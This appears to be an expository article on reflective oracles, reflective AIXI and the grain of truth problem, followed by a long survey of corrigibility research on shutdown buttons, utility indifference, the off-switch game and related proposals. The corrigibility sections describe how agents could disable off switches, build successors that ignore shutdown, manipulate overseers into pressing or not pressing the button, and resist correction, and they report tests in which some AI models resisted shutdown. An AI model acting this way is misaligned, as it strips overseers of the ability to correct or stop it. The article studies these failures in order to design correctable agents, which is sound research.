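An agent can use such an oracle to choose the better of two actions. In the 2015 paper's example, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15. Let the utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome, be 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15. The agent refers to a comparison program that returns 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

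Here the comparison program returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle gives. Since 0.375 is below one half, the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half, and either answer would be fine.

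This is a roundabout way to choose $20 over $15, but it becomes useful when the outcome depends on other agents of the same kind. An agent that estimated each action's value by simulating its world could loop forever, but this agent makes one call to the oracle and stops.

When several such agents interact, each comparison program uses the other agents' actual behaviour. An agent always takes the strictly better action if there is one, and randomises only between equally good actions. No agent can therefore gain by changing only its own strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

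In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let m be the probability that the matcher plays heads and n the probability that the opponent does. The matcher's expected payoff is n for heads and 1 − n for tails, so its comparison program returns 1 with probability (n − (1 − n) + 1)/2 = n. The same calculation for the opponent gives 1 − m.

- If n is above one half, the matcher always plays heads, so m = 1. The opponent's comparison program then never returns 1, so the opponent always plays tails and n = 0, a contradiction.
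- If n is below one half, the matcher always plays tails, so m = 0. The opponent's program then always returns 1, so the opponent always plays heads and n = 1, another contradiction.
- So n is one half. The opponent randomises only if 1 − m is also one half, so m is one half as well.

Each player chooses heads half the time, as in the game-theoretic solution, but the randomness comes from the oracle instead of from coin flips added to the players' strategies.

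### Why a reflective oracle exists

To prove that an oracle can meet this definition, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program returns 1. They define a rule for correcting any such table, under which each answer must obey the two conditions and each program's entry must agree with the entries for the states it can reach in its next step. A table that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle.

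An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem applies only if the set of permitted corrections has no gaps. Random answers make this possible, because without them the required answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passed p.

Conversely, for suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

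### What the oracle assumes

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a liar program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself instead of asking, and then do the opposite. The liar program's behavior would not depend on chance, so a 50 percent answer from the oracle could not resolve the contradiction.

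The agents must also share one oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they reach. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to swerve to the same side. "Both left", "both right" and "both at random" are all Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem provides an oracle for each. Two drivers with different oracles could crash, and the theory does not explain how real agents would agree on one.

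These agents also use the causal reasoning criticized in the 2014 agenda, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even against exact copies of themselves, while FairBot does better.

### Reflective AIXI

The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, has the same limitation as the programs in Matching Pennies. Marcus Hutter designed it by combining Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can consider any computable environment, but it is not computable itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) described this as a fundamental flaw, since the real world does contain equally powerful systems.

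Giving the predictor a stronger ordinary oracle does not help. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the best predictor for programs with a given deterministic oracle always needs more power than that oracle supplies. A stronger oracle enlarges the set of programs to predict, so the predictor again needs more power than the oracle supplies.

Reflective AIXI closes the gap by considering environments that are programs with access to the same reflective oracle as the agent. Some of these programs may never finish, so the oracle fills in the missing probability to make every program's predictions complete. A program with the oracle can then combine all these predictions, so the predictor belongs to the class it predicts. The agent chooses actions by the same kind of comparison as in the $20 example, so its possible worlds can include other reflective AIXIs.

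The early versions used oracles that answered questions about whole strings of output, because an environment never stops producing observations. A later LessWrong post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, returned to simpler oracles that answer questions about a single bit.

### The grain of truth problem

Reflective AIXI can model its rivals, but it still has to learn what they do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players in an endlessly repeated game. If each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others really use, and plays the best response to its beliefs, then their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

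Leike and colleagues give a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on a list cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects an opponent from this list does best with another strategy on the list, so both players can have a grain of truth. This no longer holds if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, because the best response may then not be on the list.

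Before 2015, researchers knew only small examples like this one, and several proofs seemed to rule out larger ones. Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. This set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself.

They also showed that one of these oracles is **limit-computable**, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge on the right answers. A user can stop the program at any time and take its latest guess, but never knows how close that guess is. The 2015 proof showed that an oracle exists but gave no way to find one. The new procedure builds one in stages. At stage k, it assigns rounded probabilities to the answers to the first k questions, then runs the programs for k steps to check for violations. If no option passes the check, it goes back and changes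 an earlier choice. Each stage has finitely many options, so every choice eventually settles. This makes the theory possible to approximate, though not practical.

A grain of truth does not ensure that players respond optimally to each other when they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails because it believes that any departure will probably bring zero reward forever. The opponent always plays heads because of a similar belief. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, and either player could do better by changing strategy, but their beliefs keep them from experimenting.

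The solution is an older method called Thompson sampling. An agent picks one possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to correct its mistakes. If every player does this, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

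### Known and unknown games

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They thank Fallenstein for feedback, and write that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

They prove that in a known, computable game that repeats forever, players who start with suitably broad beliefs and always act on them come to play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others reason the same way. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller proof that Thompson sampling leads to approximate equilibrium. The game doesn't have to repeat, and the players may start out unaware that anyone else exists.

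These results seem to conflict with an argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the result depend even more on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share the same oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

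### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Google researchers, also uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own behaviour. These agents have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, where the 2015 agents would defect.

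Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, if they have a grain of truth, approach a new type of equilibrium in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The researchers build on reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth.

A single agent can face the grain of truth problem too. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces an agent that learns to predict how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment. That reward depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on its future predictions. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own rewards, and they note that a reflective oracle can satisfy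 this condition.

Kusum found that the oracle also helps with pure prediction. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition, but the reflective version always learns it, because one of its hypotheses follows the rule on the repeated bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. There is a limit to how much worse the predictor can do than any hypothesis it considers, so its errors on the repeated bits shrink to zero.

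Self-prediction also brings back the problem of self-trust. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its decisions. Ordinary AIXI assumes it will carry out its plans, so it would keep going back into those rooms. A version that uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions can learn to stay out. But if the same agent wants to swim from one island to another, it may never jump in, even though it swims well, because it is not certain that it will choose to swim once in the water.

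Wyeth proposed a theorem that enough self-trust makes such an agent nearly optimal, but later marked the proof as broken. Wyeth also no longer expects the theory of AIXI to directly explain how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's unlimited computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

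## Accepting correction and shutdown

An agent that reasons perfectly about itself and its rivals may still have the wrong goal. Its makers would then want to change the goal or turn the agent off, and the agent would usually have a reason to stop them. Suppose it aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and its programmers want to give it a different goal. The agent would make fewer paperclips after the change, which is a loss by its current goal. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers made a mistake, because knowing what they want doesn't make it want the same thing. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent without this incentive.

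Under the definition in "Corrigibility", a corrigible agent must at least tolerate correction and shutdown, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must remain correctable as it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI released the paper in October 2014, and its team page names Soares as the primary author. Armstrong, a co-author, supplied the paper's main technique, utility indifference.

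The 2014 agenda had already argued against simply penalising deception. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction or shutdown, because a smarter agent with that incentive may find a way around its restraints.

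### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that turns the agent off. In their model the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did and acts once more. There are two utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a value. U_N describes the agent's normal goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent meets five conditions:

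1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination uses U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. Suppose normal running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2. Suppose also that someone will press the button with probability one-half, and that disabling it lowers the agent's utility by 1.

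- Leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.
- Disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent disables the button. Making shutdown more valuable can cause the opposite problem. If shutdown were worth 20, the agent would want the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press it.

Utility indifference adds a correction to the value of shutdown so that the agent expects the same value whether or not it is shut down. In this example the correction is 8, which makes shutdown worth 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

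A fixed bonus of 8 would stop working as soon as the agent's prospects changed. If normal running became worth 30, leaving the button alone would be worth 20 and disabling it 29. If normal running fell to 4, the agent would prefer to be off. The correction f therefore has to depend on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E stands for the expected value. The first term adds what the agent would have expected to gain if the button were not pressed, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from U_S if the button is pressed. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f is fixed, so if the button has been pressed, the agent does what U_S rewards and shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not accept any loss to its normal goal, however small, to change the probability that someone presses the button.

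### Where utility indifference fails

An agent that won't sacrifice any utility to disable the button won't sacrifice any to keep it working either. If the agent in the example can disable the button without losing utility, both choices are worth 10 and it has no reason to prefer a working button. If disabling the button brings even a tiny gain, the agent disables it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

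The same weakness affects successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and U_S assigns −100 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running.

| | Normal running | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Shutdown after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
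| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent saves the 0.1 and builds machines that ignore the button, because the correction fully compensates it for the bad shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure but still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs.

Their version has a problem with beliefs too. The correction gives every action the value it would have if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as if nobody will. Suppose the agent gains 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

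The proof about manipulation does not rule this out, because it covers only actions that leave the agent worse off when the button stays unpressed, and the arm makes those cases better. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down. An agent that expects people to shut it down after good news also has a reason to change those people.

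Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might solve the coin problem. They found the problem with successors harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. It is also unclear how much of its resources an agent should devote to staying correctable. If there were no limit, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Even U_S is hard to define. An agent that stops every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles its unfinished building may have to keep running for days.

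### Fallenstein's further analysis

Fallenstein later examined a version closer to Armstrong's original proposal, in which the shutdown signal travels along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If the signal gets through, the agent switches goals and receives compensation equal to what it would have expected had the signal failed. It therefore plans as if any signal will fail. Fallenstein found no way for the agent to repeat the trick with the coin if it cannot influence the wire, but she had no proof that none exists.

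The agent would still accept terrible bets. Suppose the button's signal has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of failing. The agent tells a businessperson that it will make sure someone presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson will pay the agent ten times as much. The businessperson gladly agrees, and the agent almost certainly loses everything.

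The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every way of combining the two goals must have bad consequences, including ways more complicated than adding a correction. She replied that the answer depends on what it means to pursue the normal goal before anyone presses the button. *Corrigibility* uses a definition that fixes what the agent does in every situation, so any other utility function that fits it produces the same behaviour and the same faults. A different definition might avoid those faults, but no theorem can settle which definitions are acceptable. Her answer leaves open whether a corrigible agent is possible.

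### Uncertainty about what people want

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau took another approach in 2016 by changing how an agent learns. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, they showed that interruptions need not distort what an agent learns, but the guarantee applies only to some learning algorithms and only in the long run.

The off-switch game, published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, gives the agent a reason to want human control. The agent tries to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks a planned action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0. If the agent waits and the person knows the action's value, they will allow the action if it is worth 10 and switch the agent off if it is worth −10. Waiting therefore has an expected value of ½ × 10 +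 ½ × 0 = 5.

The agent accepts shutdown because the person's decision gives it information. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a programming error can remove this incentive. If an error makes the agent certain that a harmful action is worth 10, it has nothing to learn from a person who reaches for the switch. In a similar, earlier example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

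Carey's objection is serious because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in the agent's design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) likewise points out that the off-switch game assumes an agent that already tries to serve a human's values, and building one is a difficult open problem. Later work found that even such an agent may resist being switched off if it knows something the person doesn't, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025). It may expect the person to switch it off by mistake.

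### Indifference to how long the agent runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. These agents can still prefer one outcome to another when both involve running for the same length of time. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

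| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each running time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either running time.

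Thornley proves that such an agent never resists if two further assumptions hold. The first is that a competent agent will not give up anything it values to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference among, just as someone who likes every ice cream flavour equally would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. The second is that resisting always uses up something the agent values. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance takes time and energy. To handle exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down.

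An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that exact copies would share the original's indifference. To build helpers without it, the agent would probably have to train them, and would then face the problem of getting them to do what it wants. This makes resistant helpers less likely, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid building them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this kind of indifference makes agents less useful. In one test environment, an agent collects coins and can press a button to run for longer. An ordinary agent learns to press it whenever the extra time brings more coins. An agent trained to be indifferent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however many coins it gives up. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather have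 the money whether or not they end up in jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a stranger asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. The driver would rather have kept the $10 whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, but paying makes the damage much less likely. Thornley replies that the driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to saving the money and having a smashed one, while the agent has no matching preference for running longer. This reply defends the agent's rationality, but its users may still want the extra coins. A related problem arises when an agent plans ahead. Thornley's full rule adds up an option's value for each possible running time and ignores how likely each time is. Given a choice between earning $1 now and $3 at the next step, the agent invests for the $3, as most users would want. But it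 would make the same choice if it were 99 percent likely to shut down before the money arrived.

Thorstad also questions how much resistance people should expect. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take it into account. Thorstad reports that in recent tests some leading AI models resisted shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance. Carey's objection limits the theoretical argument, because an agent with a badly specified goal may care too little about human preferences for the request to matter.

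### Ranking obedience above the task

Utility indifference leaves an agent with no reason to protect its off switch. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent a reason by using five scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The task score has an upper limit, and Nayebi weights the scores so that an agent acting without approval always loses more than it could gain by lying, making irreversible changes and completing the task.

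Nayebi proves that if the scores are exact, the best policy in a single round always waits for approval and leaves the switch working. If the agent has to learn the scores and gets them slightly wrong, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that grows with the size of the errors. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate measures of qualities such as honesty and impact. Nayebi writes that current measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working for hours with software tools will need richer training data.

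Nayebi's guarantee covers successors only because he assumes that every new agent inherits the same five scores. If an attacker rewrites the scores, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, since such a procedure could also determine whether any program eventually halts, which is impossible. The agent's behaviour can still feasibly be checked over a limited number of steps.

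Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who refuses an action whenever the available information suggests that shutdown would be better. The agent asks for approval before every action, so the overseer has to make that judgment each time.
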